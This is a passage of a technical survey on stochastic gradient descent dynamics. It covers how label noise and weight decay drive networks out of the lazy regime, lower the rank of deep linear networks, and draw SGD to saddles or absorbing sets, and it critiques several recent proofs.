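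*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, 2026) studies an escape in which two layers depend on each other. The input consists of d patches of d numbers each. The first layer projects every patch onto the same hidden direction and applies a nonlinear function. The second layer projects the d results onto another hidden direction and applies the function again. SGD trains both layers at once, and the proof tracks one overlap per layer, m₁ and m₂.

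The function has information exponent 1, so either layer would be easy to learn if the other were already correct. But when the overlaps m₁ and m₂ are both near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the other. This is the same saddle as in the scalar factorised model, where the sum of the factors grows and their difference shrinks.

A further difficulty is that the second layer's inputs are outputs of a nonlinear function and are not Gaussian. Dai and Bruna compare the loss with the one that Gaussian inputs would give. This comparison requires that no coordinate of the hidden directions is large, so that no single patch dominates the output. Its error depends on the largest coordinates of the second layer's trained and hidden directions. The proof changes method at a stopping time, when (m₁ + m₂)² first exceeds a fixed multiple of the size of these coordinates. By then m₁ + m₂ has grown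 from about d^(−1/2) to about d^(−1/4). After this time the drift clearly outweighs the error, but before it the proof needs a finer error bound based on the cubes of the coordinates.

Each part takes order log(d)/η steps, with η of order 1/(d·log d), so SGD leaves the plateau after order d·log² d samples. The general theorem gives the same count for k = 2. A larger step size of order 1/d then brings both overlaps to within ε of 1 in order d·log(1/ε) more steps.

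For functions with an information exponent above 1, the drift at a random start is smaller than the error in the Gaussian comparison, so the proof fails. SGD also failed in Dai and Bruna's simulations of this case.

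## A two-layer linear network trained on noisy labels

A region can be bad even where the loss is low. In the lazy regime, for example, the weights barely move from their starting values. Once the network fits its data, the gradient is close to zero, so no downward slope leads out. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how random errors in the training labels can push a network out of this regime.

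### The network and its lazy regime

The network has m neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i, which is a row of the matrix W, and an output weight a_i. For an input x with d independent standard Gaussian entries, the network predicts

aᵀWx = Σ a_i(w_i·x).

The network's output equals θ·x with θ = Σ a_i w_i, so the model is linear in x, although the loss is not convex in the weights. The true labels are θ*·x for some fixed vector θ*.

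At each step, SGD draws one example and shifts its label by +σ or −σ with equal probability. The shift is drawn afresh every time, even if the example has appeared before. Write g for the prediction minus the shifted label. The loss is g²/2, and one step is

w_i ← w_i − ηg·a_i·x,
a_i ← a_i − ηg·(w_i·x).

The initial entries of W are Gaussian with variance 1/d and those of a are Gaussian with variance 1/m. Each w_i therefore has length about 1, and each a_i has size about 1/√m.

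Zhang and colleagues define the lazy regime as the set of weights for which every w_i is within 1/√m of its starting value, or within 0.01 when m = 10⁴. Ordinary training stays well within this limit. θ must move a distance of about 1 to fit the data, but this change is spread across 10,000 neurons. If d = 10, each a_i moves by about 0.0003 and each w_i by about 0.00001.

### How label noise shrinks the first layer

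Squaring the length of w_i after one step gives

‖w_i‖² − 2ηg·a_i(w_i·x) + η²g²a_i²‖x‖².

The middle term is of order η and can have either sign. But −ηg(w_i·x) is exactly the change in a_i, so the middle term is 2a_i times that change. For any number, twice its old value times its change equals the change in its square minus the square of its change. Substituting this gives

change in (‖w_i‖² − a_i²) = −η²g²·[(w_i·x)² − a_i²‖x‖²].

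All terms of order η cancel. The first term in the brackets comes from the squared movement of a_i and the second from the squared movement of w_i. Since a_i is small, the first term is usually larger, so ‖w_i‖² − a_i² usually falls.

Over many steps, the second-layer weight a_i oscillates without moving far, so a_i² hardly changes. But the squares of its movements add up, and the first-layer weights w_i shrink as a result, because ‖w_i‖² must fall by almost the same total.

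Without label noise, this process soon stops because g goes to zero as the network fits the data. Label noise keeps the average of g² at σ² or more. If a_i is negligible, ‖w_i‖² shrinks on average by a fraction of at least about η²σ² per step.

The scalar factorised model, whose two factors are x and y, shows the same effect. With label noise, one step gives exactly

new (x² − y²) = (1 − η²g²)·(x² − y²).

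Exact GD stays at the unbalanced minimum (4, ¼). With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, label noise reduces the imbalance by about 0.01% per step and moves the parameters along the valley towards a balanced minimum. This rate is proportional to η² because label noise moves the parameters only through the update, and the balancing depends on the square of that movement. Perturbed GD also balances the factors, but at a rate proportional to η, because its noise adds weight decay to the average gradient, which the update multiplies by η once.

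### The escape time

Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/m), all m neurons have left the lazy regime by step

T₁ = 384√(log m) / (σ²η²√m).

This is stronger than an exit from the region as they define it, which would require only one neuron to move more than 1/√m.

For m = 10⁴, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, T₁ is about 117,000 steps. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires η to be at most 1/C⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C, and even C = 2 would limit η to about 10⁻²⁹.

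SGD would not be stable at this step size either, because one step multiplies the error on the sampled example by about 1 − ηm, which is −99 here. Stability requires η to be below about 2/m, or 0.0002. At η = 0.0001, the formula gives 1.2 billion steps.

The true time is probably much shorter. A neuron of length 1 has left once its length falls to 0.99, so its squared length must fall by 0.02. At an average decrease of at least η²σ² per step, this takes at most about two million steps. The theorem's constant is larger because the proof counts only the steps with a large decrease and covers neurons with initial lengths up to √(2 log m), or 4.3.

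The theorem also assumes that the target is small, with ‖θ*‖ at most m^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in the example. The true labels then have a variance of at most 0.01, compared with 1 for the label noise.

### The proof by contradiction

If some neuron stayed in the lazy regime for all T₁ steps, its length could fall by at most 1/√m. But the proof shows that noise would shrink it by more than that, which is a contradiction.

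Write Δ for the change in ‖w_i‖² − a_i² at one step, divided by η². Lemma 4.3 bounds Δ while the neuron is still in the lazy regime and |a_i| is at most m^(−1/4):

- Δ is at most −σ²/16 with probability at least ¼.
- Δ is positive with probability at most 2√(d/π)/m^(1/8), and it is then at most a constant.

For the first bound, the shift in the label adds to the prediction error with probability at least 1/2, in which case g² is at least σ². Independently of this, the input has a large enough component along w_i with probability greater than 1/2.

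An increase requires an input that is almost perpendicular to w_i. With d = 10 and a typical |a_i| of 0.01, about 2% of inputs are close enough to perpendicular. The lemma's bound exceeds 1 for d = 10 and m = 10⁴, so it is informative only for wider networks.

Over T₁ steps, one expects at least T₁/4 large decreases. By Chernoff's inequality, which bounds how far a count of random events falls below its mean, the probability of fewer than T₁/8 is at most (2/e)^(T₁/8). With T₁/8 of them, the total decrease is

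η² · (σ²/16) · (T₁/8) = 3√(log m)/√m.

The occasional increases add up to a smaller order of magnitude, and a_i² can account for at most 1/√m. The neuron's squared length must therefore fall by nearly 3√(log m)/√m. Dividing this by the sum of its initial and final lengths gives the fall in its length. That fall should exceed 1/√m, which would contradict the assumption.

The constant 384 is slightly too small for this last step. The published calculation bounds the sum of the two lengths by about √(2 log m), but each length alone can be that large. In the example, the squared length can fall by up to 0.086 within the regime, but the proof guarantees a fall of only about 0.081. Replacing 384 with 512 fixes this.

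A union bound over the m neurons completes the proof. It adds little to the failure probability, because (2/e)^(T₁/8) is very small for any realistic T₁. The failure probability of order 1/m comes from unusually large initial weights and from the chance that some a_i becomes too large. Running more steps doesn't reduce it, so we can't choose the failure probability δ freely, as we usually can with a high-probability bound.

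### Keeping the second layer small

The argument so far depends on every |a_i| staying below m^(−1/4) for T₁ steps. Zhang and colleagues try to prove this with a supermartingale and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, but they miscalculate the exponent in the inequality. Their own limits on the size of each step give an exponent of order −m^(−2/3)/log m, not −m^(1/12)/log m. The correct exponent goes to zero as m grows, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

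A sharper estimate of the step size would not be enough. If a_i were a free random walk with steps of size ησ, it would typically travel a distance of ησ√T₁, which is 34 times the permitted m^(−1/4) when m = 10⁴.

The claim is still plausible, because when the second-layer weights a_i drift, the predictions change and the gradient pushes the weights back. With W held fixed and m = 10⁴, d = 10, σ = 1 and η = 0.0001, the calculated standard deviation of this oscillation is below 0.001, far under the limit of 0.1. A complete proof would have to use this restoring force.

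### Why the time grows like 1/η²

At a saddle, the slope amplifies the small displacement caused by noise, so the escape time grows like 1/η, up to a logarithm, and depends only weakly on σ. In the lazy regime, nothing amplifies the displacement, and escape depends entirely on noise effects of size η²σ² that accumulate one step at a time. Halving η therefore makes T₁ four times as long, and dividing σ by ten makes it a hundred times as long. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same scaling for regions without drift.

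According to the theorem, the escape time falls roughly as 1/√m with network width m, because the definition of the regime becomes stricter as m grows. Halving ‖w_i‖² still takes about 0.7/(η²σ²) steps at any width.

### From leaving the regime to learning features

Leaving the lazy regime is a small change, since a neuron that has lost 1% of its length still points in nearly its original direction. Zhang and colleagues start their second phase much later, when every ‖w_i‖ and every |a_i| is at most √η. If the squared lengths kept shrinking at a rate of η²σ², reaching that point would take about 900 million steps for η = 0.0001, compared with two million to leave the lazy regime.

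The paper analyses a simulated process and doesn't prove that SGD with label noise gets there. In the simulated process, each a_i jumps at random between −η^(1/4), 0 and η^(1/4), while the first layer follows GD. For m = 1/√η, the average squared length of the neurons falls to √η at some point within 1/η² steps.

The hops change the predictions by an amount proportional to the first-layer weights, so GD reduces the resulting loss by shrinking those weights, which resembles weight decay. However, the hops are much larger than the real oscillations. At η = 0.0001, each hop is 0.1, whereas a step of label noise moves a_i by about 0.0001. The first layer therefore shrinks at a rate of about 2η^1.5 in the simulation, which at this η is 200 times faster than η²σ² with σ = 1.

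All weights are now close to zero, so the network is near the saddle at the origin. It escapes this saddle in the second phase, which Zhang and colleagues analyse using GD without noise. The component of each neuron's weights along the growing direction is multiplied by about 1 + η‖θ*‖ at each step, which turns w_i towards θ* or −θ*.

The paper's alignment lemma puts this at log(1/η)/‖θ*‖ steps. But over that many steps the weights grow by a factor of only about 1 + η·log(1/η), which is close to 1. The time should be longer by a factor of order 1/η, as at any other saddle.

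After alignment, θ converges to θ* within log(1/η)/(η‖θ*‖²) steps, up to an error of order η·log(1/η). This result also assumes GD and starts from perfectly aligned neurons. The three parts of the analysis thus use three different algorithms, and no theorem covers a single run of SGD with label noise from start to solution.

### Experiments

In synthetic experiments with the two-layer network, Zhang and colleagues observed both phases in a single run. The neurons' average length fell first, and then their alignment with θ* rose.

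They also switched the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps. The first layer shrank only while the noise was on. The output weights oscillated around zero during those periods and settled when the noise stopped. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because the same run alternates between periods with and without noise.

For nonlinear networks, they trained WideResNets, a family of image classifiers, on 64 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used full-batch GD, so label noise was the only source of randomness. Without label noise, the loss curves resembled those of a linearised model, as expected in the lazy regime. With label noise, the curves were clearly different and the norm of the first layer fell. They used so few images because the computation needed for the linearised model grows with the square of the number of images.

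They ran a larger test with ResNet-18, another image classifier, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. At each step, a label had a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random wrong one. After 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, test accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary SGD. The networks trained with noisy labels also kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which suggests sparser solutions. But they didn't measure whether either network was in the lazy regime, so the gain could have another cause. They also left out momentum and weight decay, and weight decay can push networks out of the lazy regime.

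Mechanisms other than noise can drive escape. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, then applies it to the current weights. Full-batch SAM, which has no sampling noise, also departed from the linearised model on the 64 images.

The theory covers only linear activations, squared loss and Gaussian inputs. Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear networks and classification to future work, although most of their image experiments involve them.

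### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is a linear model whose coefficient vector is the entrywise product of two trainable vectors. Each coordinate is therefore a copy of the scalar factorised model, and the data couple the copies. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that label noise helps such networks recover a sparse solution. The role of noise in ordinary SGD is less clear. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 result that noise promotes sparsity in diagonal networks, but describes it as an open question whether noise is crucial to the kind of solution SGD finds in general.

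*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proves a high-probability result for ordinary SGD noise. Each coefficient in the network has the form u² − v², the product of u + v and u − v. The imbalance between the squares of these two factors is 4uv. The labels have no noise, so the only randomness comes from drawing a fresh input at each step.

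They replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation that matches it in high dimension without requiring the step size to go to zero. With every u and v starting at 1 and every true coefficient equal to 1, the equation gives

uv = exp(−4η²I(t))

in every coordinate, where I(t) is the loss accumulated up to time t and one unit of time is d steps. Noise therefore reduces the imbalance at order η², as it does in the network with label noise. But sampling noise vanishes as the loss goes to zero, whereas label noise persists. If the total accumulated loss is finite, uv stops shrinking at a positive value.

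García Malaxechebarría and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size and with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss stays below a constant times an exponentially decreasing function of time. They measure distance from the solution with an entropy averaged over all coordinates, and track it until either this average or the entropy of a single coordinate reaches a barrier. Before that time the average tends to shrink, and they use an exponential supermartingale to bound the probability that it ever reaches its barrier. They show separately that no single coordinate's entropy is likely to reach its barrier.

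The theorem allows any step size below a numerical constant, but its proof requires a stricter condition because it must show that all d coordinates stay below their barrier at once. As d grows, that condition can hold only if the step size shrinks roughly like 1/log d.

Each coordinate has a saddle at u = v = 0. The run starts away from this saddle and stays away from it forever, because u² + v² is at least 2uv and uv has a positive limit. The theorem gives no escape time for a run that starts at or near the saddle. The exponential bound for all future times applies only to the differential equation, because the comparison with SGD covers only a fixed multiple of d steps.

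Noise can't move a coordinate that starts exactly at this saddle. The stochastic gradient with respect to u is proportional to u, and the same holds for v, so both stay at zero whatever the sample. Label noise doesn't change this, since it only affects the number that multiplies u or v.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, encounter this barrier in networks with any number of layers. If all layers start with equal weights, each coefficient is a power uᴸ, where L is the number of layers, and u can't cross zero during training. They therefore write each coefficient as a difference uᴸ − vᴸ, which can take either sign while u and v remain positive. For this model they prove that GD and SGD converge if the step size is suitably limited, and they relate the solution to a weighted ℓ1-minimisation problem, which favours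 sparse coefficients. Noise could not have helped the original model cross the saddle, but the new parametrisation removes the need to cross it.

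## Deep linear networks, where noise lowers the rank

In a diagonal linear network, a coordinate whose weights are all zero stays at zero regardless of the noise. A fully connected deep linear network can similarly lose whole directions of its matrix, and SGD noise can help remove them. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that with weight decay and at least three layers, SGD can move from a high-rank matrix to a lower-rank one but not back.

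### Local minima of different ranks

A deep linear network with L layers represents a matrix as a product A = W_L ⋯ W_1. Wang and Jacot use it to fill in the missing entries of a matrix A* with N known entries. The loss is

(1/2N)·Σ (A*_ij − A_ij)² + λ(‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²),

where the sum runs over the known entries and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Each step of SGD uses one known entry, drawn at random with replacement. The goal is to find the matrix of lowest rank that fits the known entries, which is an NP-hard problem in general.

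If an L-layer linear network produces a matrix with singular values s_i, its squared weights add up to at least L·Σ s_i^(2/L). For two layers, this bound is twice the sum of the singular values, which is a convex penalty, and the loss has only global minima and strict saddles. For three layers, the bound is 3·Σ s_i^(2/3), which has infinite slope at zero. The loss can then have separate local minima of different ranks, and the zero matrix is always a local minimum.

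To see why the third layer matters, suppose each of three layers has weight w along a single direction, so their product is w³, and the target is 1. For the loss ½(1 − w³)² + 3λw², a GD step adds η(1 − w³)w² to each weight to improve the fit and subtracts 2ηλw for weight decay. When w is below about 2λ, weight decay is stronger and w shrinks toward zero. With two layers, both terms are proportional to w near zero, so a weak direction can still grow if λ is below ½.

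If GD would fit the data without weight decay, a small enough λ keeps it from ending at too low a rank. But GD can also converge to a minimum whose rank is too high, and Wang and Jacot know of no similar remedy for that.

### Sets that SGD cannot leave

For each rank r, Wang and Jacot define a set B_r of weights that satisfy three conditions:

- Every layer has ‖W_ℓ‖² ≤ C.
- Neighbouring layers are nearly balanced, which means that W_ℓW_ℓᵀ and W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} differ by at most a small amount, set by a constant ε₁.
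- Every layer has approximate rank at most r + ε₂.

A layer's approximate rank is a sum over its squared singular values x, where each x above a threshold α adds 1 and each smaller one adds x(2α − x)/α². For α = 0.01, a layer with squared singular values 4, 1 and 0.001 has an approximate rank of 2.19. At any critical point of the loss, neighbouring layers are exactly balanced, so all layers have the same singular values and rank. With suitable constants, B_r therefore contains every critical point of rank r or less and none of higher rank.

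Their main result is Theorem 5 in the preprint and Theorem 3.2 in the version that Wang and Jacot (2024) published at the ICLR conference. For λ > 0, suitable constants and a small enough step size, SGD never leaves B_r. For r ≥ 1, it also enters B_r from any weights θ(t) with probability

P(θ(t+T) ∈ B_r | θ(t)) ≥ (r / min(d_in, d_out))ᵀ,

where the exponent on the right is the number of steps T, and A has d_out rows and d_in columns. T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithms. By repeated trials, SGD reaches B_r with probability 1, which makes it an *absorbing set*. In the terms of the earlier proofs, the bad region is everything outside B_r, and SGD escapes from it for good.

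Whether the result holds for "any weights" depends on η. In the appendix, the limit on η becomes stricter as the initial weights grow, because SGD with a fixed step size would otherwise diverge from distant starting points.

SGD stays in B_r because weight decay competes with the gradient, as in the three-layer example. If the layers are balanced and have a small singular value w in some direction, the gradient from any known entry changes the weights there by an amount of order ηw^(L−1), while weight decay shrinks them by an amount of order ηλw. For small enough w, weight decay is stronger whichever entry is sampled, so no sequence of samples can make the direction grow back. The layers stay balanced because the data terms of order η cancel in W_ℓW_ℓᵀ − W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1}, as they did in the two-layer network with label noise, and weight decay keeps shrinking this difference.

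### How a run of samples lowers the rank

The proof that SGD can enter B_r starts with a matrix that has at least as many rows as columns. Weight decay first brings the norms below C and makes the layers nearly balanced, regardless of which samples SGD draws. This takes on the order of 1/(λη) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

Now choose the r columns with the most known entries. Together they hold at least a fraction r/d_in of all known entries, so each draw comes from them with at least that probability. Suppose that every draw does so for T steps. The gradient of W_1 for entry (i, j) is zero outside column j, so the other d_in − r columns of W_1 receive only weight decay and shrink exponentially. After order 1/(λη) steps, again up to logarithms, they are negligible and W_1 has approximate rank r. Because the layers are nearly balanced, the others have it too. The draws are independent,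 so the probability of such a run is at least (r/d_in)ᵀ. (The sketch in the main text has columns of the last layer decaying, but the appendix correctly uses the first.)

This argument fails for the usual way of training, which shuffles the dataset and goes through it once per epoch, because a column's entries soon run out. If a column has two known entries, at most four draws in a row can come from it, two at the end of one epoch and two at the start of the next. The proof that SGD stays in B_r holds for every choice of sample, so shuffling doesn't affect it.

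### A bound of 10⁻¹⁵ and a jump at step 2,000

In their experiments, Wang and Jacot use a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, a small number ε below it and a missing entry above it. Filling in the missing entry with 1/ε gives a matrix of rank 1, but GD almost always fills it in with a small value and ends at rank 2.

One run with ε = 0.25 and three layers used λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 after 500 steps at a smaller step size. Without its logarithm, T is 1/(λη) = 50, and the probability of reaching rank 1 within T steps is at least 1/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Repeated trials of T steps then give an expected time of at most 5.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, but in the run the second singular value vanished near step 2,000. Including the logarithm raises T to several hundred, which puts the bound even further from the observed time.

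The run of samples in the proof almost certainly did not cause this jump. The first column has two of the three known entries, so 50 draws in a row come from it with probability (2/3)⁵⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The average wait for such a run is 1.9 billion steps, and the chance of seeing one within 2,000 steps is about one in a million. The proof shows that the rank can drop from any point, and since SGD can't return, this determines where SGD must eventually end up. But the bound gives no useful estimate of when or how the drop happens.

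The theorem doesn't strictly cover this run either. For three layers, the conditions in the appendix limit η to about λ²³, ignoring constants, which is 10⁻²³ here. At that step size, T would be about 10²⁴.

The strong weight decay could also explain the drop in rank. On the loss as written, a rank-2 minimum with ε near zero has singular values that satisfy (1 − s)·s^(1/3) = 6λ. The left-hand side is at most about 0.47, so no such minimum exists when λ is above 0.08. At ε = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, the loss has no rank-2 critical point, so exact GD would also lose the second direction. Unless the code scaled λ differently, the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay.

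The experiments show that the timing of the schedule matters. Wang and Jacot started branches from the run at different times and trained them with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02. The branches started before the jump settled at rank 2, and those started after it recovered the missing entry. When they alternated between high and low values of λ and η, all the jumps happened during the high periods. With ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. Wang and Jacot note that their bounds seem to suggest the opposite, because greater depth requires an even smaller step size.

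Their theorem also shows a weakness of approximating SGD by Langevin dynamics. Gaussian noise of constant strength can carry the weights from any minimum to any other, and the process then spends most of its time where the loss is low. SGD with a small enough step size instead ends up in B_1, where the rank is approximately one or less, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend stopping before the rank falls too far.

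SGD can stay confined to a region even if its noise never vanishes. *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation* (2026), which credits Shirokoff and Zaleski (2025) with earlier results on absorbing sets, gives an example with stable points at −1 and 2, an unstable point at 0, and noise of ±0.2 at each step. Between 0 and 2, the drift away from zero exceeds 1 in places, so no sequence of draws can take the iterate across. The process therefore has two separate regions that it never leaves once inside, whereas Gaussian noise would eventually carry it across.

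### A saddle that attracts SGD

Near a low-rank matrix in B_r, weight decay does the work of holding SGD in place. But noise alone can do it too, if it vanishes at the saddle. Consider

x(t+1) = (1 + ηa)x(t),

where a is 3 or −1 with equal probability, drawn afresh at each step. Since a averages 1, the average loss is −x²/2 and the average step points away from zero. At x = 0, however, the noise is zero as well, so it cannot start an escape.

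The factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. By the law of large numbers, log|x(t)| changes at an average rate of

E[log|1 + ηa|] = ½·log|(1 + 3η)(1 − η)|

per step. This rate is negative when the product lies between −1 and 1 (and isn't zero-sized growth at the edges), which happens for 2/3 < η < 1.21. SGD then converges to the saddle from any starting point, although the average drift points the other way.

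With η = 0.8, the factor is 3.4 or 0.2. The mean of x grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, but in a typical run x shrinks to 0.82 times its size each step. A run moves away from zero only if it draws the larger factor at least 57% of the time. About 10% of runs do so over 100 steps, and fewer than one in 100,000 over 1,000 steps. In those few runs, x becomes so large that they dominate the mean.

Both |x| and x² are submartingales here, but a growing mean square does not prove escape. The Paley–Zygmund inequality does not give a useful lower bound on the chance of escape either, because the ratio of the mean of x⁴ to the square of the mean of x² roughly doubles at every step. However, |x|^0.19 is a supermartingale, so by Doob's maximal inequality the chance of ever reaching a distance r from 0 is at most (|x(0)|/r)^0.19. This bound is about 7% when |x(0)| = r/10⁶.

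For small η, the average rate is about ηE[a] − ½η²E[a²], so the saddle attracts SGD once η exceeds roughly 2E[a]/E[a²]. This approximation gives 0.4 in the example, below the exact value of 2/3, but it is accurate when the signal is weak. For example, if a is 1.01 or −0.99, the saddle attracts SGD for step sizes above 0.02. Larger batches reduce E[a²] and make attraction less likely.

In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) proved this convergence for any distribution of a for which the logarithm has a negative mean and finite variance. They also showed that a better step size can't always make escape fast. For example, if a is 1.1 or −1, growing a hundredfold takes at least about 4,000 steps for any step size up to 1. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for noisy SGD doesn't apply because it relies on added noise and a bound on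 the size of the gradient noise.

The same behaviour occurred in a network with one hidden neuron. The network outputs w₂(w₁x)² and is trained on a single input whose label is either −1 or 2. At a step size of 0.001, the runs reached the minimum loss of 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is 2.5. Above about 0.11, training diverged.

### Four outcomes at one saddle

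Label noise gives the scalar factorised model the same kind of saddle. Near the origin, a step with label ℓ multiplies the sum of the two factors by 1 + ηℓ and their difference by 1 − ηℓ. SGD learns the target only if the sum grows and the difference shrinks. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the logarithm condition to both. With a target of 1 and label noise of ±3, the labels are 4 and −2, and the condition gives the following outcomes.

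| Step size | Sum | Difference | Outcome near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Grows | Shrinks | SGD escapes in the right direction |
| 0.25 to 0.39 | Shrinks | Shrinks | SGD converges to the saddle |
| 0.39 to 0.64 | Shrinks | Grows | SGD escapes in the wrong direction |
| Above 0.64 | Grows | Grows | Both directions are unstable |

With label noise of ±2, which gives the factors in the previous example, the sum still shrinks for step sizes between 2/3 and 1.21. But the difference grows at those step sizes, so SGD leaves the origin in the wrong direction. The saddle attracts SGD along both the sum and the difference only if the label noise exceeds √5, or about 2.24.

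In several dimensions, the product of random factors becomes a product of random matrices. Its long-run growth rate is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. When this exponent is negative, the linearised process converges to the saddle from every starting point. Ziyin and colleagues call a point a *Type-II saddle* when every sample's gradient vanishes there along the directions without upward curvature. Symmetries between neurons create many such saddles, and networks with small initial weights start near one.

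They trained a two-layer network with 200 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs on noisy data, and the rank of its second layer fell roughly where a simplified version of the condition predicted. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random, and stronger label noise produced sparse layers at certain learning rates.

### Collapse to smaller networks

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of set that SGD can't leave once it is exactly inside them. In one, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero (SGD stays in this set only if the activation function is zero at zero). In the other, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients for every sample. A network in either set behaves like one with fewer neurons.

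They use a stochastic differential equation to determine when SGD approaches such a set. In one dimension, if the distance x from the set grows at an average rate μ with noise of size ζx, then log x grows at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so the set attracts the process when μ < ζ²/2. For a single neuron with label noise, attraction depends on how the learning rate times the noise variance compares with the correlation between inputs and labels.

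One-dimensional examples exaggerate what noise can do by itself. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) generalises the supermartingale argument by using a small power of the distance to the set. If the noise is equally strong in all directions away from the set, noise alone can trap the process only when there is one such direction. With two or more, the exact gradient or weight decay must also pull the process towards the set. Real gradient noise is often very uneven across directions, so this result doesn't rule out collapse in large networks, but it makes weight decay a more likely contributor.

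Their theorem bounds the probability that a run already near the set moves away from it, but not the time a run takes to reach it. In experiments with small image classifiers and a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, they observed groups of neurons merging in steps and found that weight decay also drives merging under the AdamW optimizer. Their model of these steps assumes that the average number of separate groups never increases during the period under study.

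Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. After at least 100,000 steps, some layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. The pattern for batch size was more complicated, though smaller batches should have had the same effect as higher learning rates if the noise depended only on the learning rate divided by the batch size.

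### Rank loss without weight decay

Label noise can also lower the rank at small step sizes, without attracting SGD to a saddle. In *SGD vs GD* (2024), Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion study a two-layer linear network and place all its weights in one matrix Θ, with one row per hidden neuron. The exact gradient flow preserves the determinant of ΘᵀΘ, so Θ keeps full rank if it starts with it. With label noise, the determinant shrinks exponentially.

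The smallest case needs only two neurons with scalar inputs and outputs. Write (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) for their weights, so that the network's coefficient is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. For an input of 1 and a prediction error g, SGD subtracts ηg·y_i from x_i and ηg·x_i from y_i. One step therefore gives exactly

new (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) = (1 − η²g²)·(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

The quantity in brackets is zero when the two neurons' weight vectors are parallel, in which case Θ has rank 1. The factor 1 − η²g² also shrank the imbalance in the scalar model. With label noise of ±1 and η = 0.01, the determinant x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ shrinks to a hundredth of its value in about 46,000 steps once the network fits the data.

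In the continuous-time model of Varre and colleagues, the determinant of ΘᵀΘ follows a deterministic curve even though the weights are random. It decays at a rate proportional to the step size and the noise variance. But a determinant near zero means only that at least one singular value is small, and if the hidden layer is narrower than the number of inputs plus outputs, the determinant is zero from the start.

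Varre and colleagues derive equations for each singular value of the first layer in a network with one output. Noise pushes these values apart, so the larger ones tend to grow and the smaller ones to shrink. They point out that the analysis of linear networks by Chen and colleagues does not capture this repulsion, because it assumes a special structure for the noise.

Ordinary SGD adds no noise to the labels, but sampling examples at random can have the same effect. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) shows that, for squared loss, an SGD step on one example equals a full-batch step with randomly shifted labels. The variance of these shifts is proportional to the current loss, so results on label noise are a guide to ordinary SGD only while the loss stays high.

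The noise in a single step is also restricted in direction. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) states that the covariance of SGD noise, measured on a matrix of similarities between training examples, has rank at most twice the number of outputs. The proof sketch supports this limit for the noise from one batch, but the noise from different batches could still point in different directions.

### Excess rank and needed directions

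Whether losing rank helps depends on which directions disappear. In the 2 × 2 completion problem, the second direction comes only from a poor guess for the missing entry, so removing it gives the right answer. If the true matrix had rank 2, removing that direction would lose information.

Chen and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a model where one linear network learns from the noisy outputs of another. Under strong assumptions about the initial weights and the noise, each singular value evolves separately. A direction with strength s in the training data collapses when s < ηζ²/2, where ζ² is now the noise variance. Weak directions mostly reflect random errors in the outputs, so leaving them out reduces overfitting. But the condition doesn't depend on whether a direction matters for the task, so weak directions that do matter also collapse.

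A high learning rate has a lasting effect in this model. With s = 0.1 and ζ² = 4, the threshold at η = 0.1 is 0.2, and the direction typically shrinks by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, over 1,000 steps. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces the threshold to 0.02, so the direction can grow again, but it needs about 12,500 steps to return to its original size. If training stops earlier, the trained network leaves this direction out.

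This may help explain why a long period at a high learning rate improves the final accuracy of image classifiers. Chen and colleagues trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 at different times. The later they lowered it, the fewer distinct neurons the networks had at that point and the higher their final test accuracy was, even though accuracy had stopped improving before the earliest drop. Both trends fit the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that the merging of neurons caused the gain.

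Ziyin and colleagues found both effects in their 2023 experiments. With strong label noise, ResNet-18 generalised best near the boundary of the region where it collapsed. In sparse regression, however, a high learning rate set more coefficients to zero than are zero in the correct solution. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) also reports that too much label noise slows or prevents convergence. In its experiment, the label noise stops after 1,000 steps, which lets the network settle.

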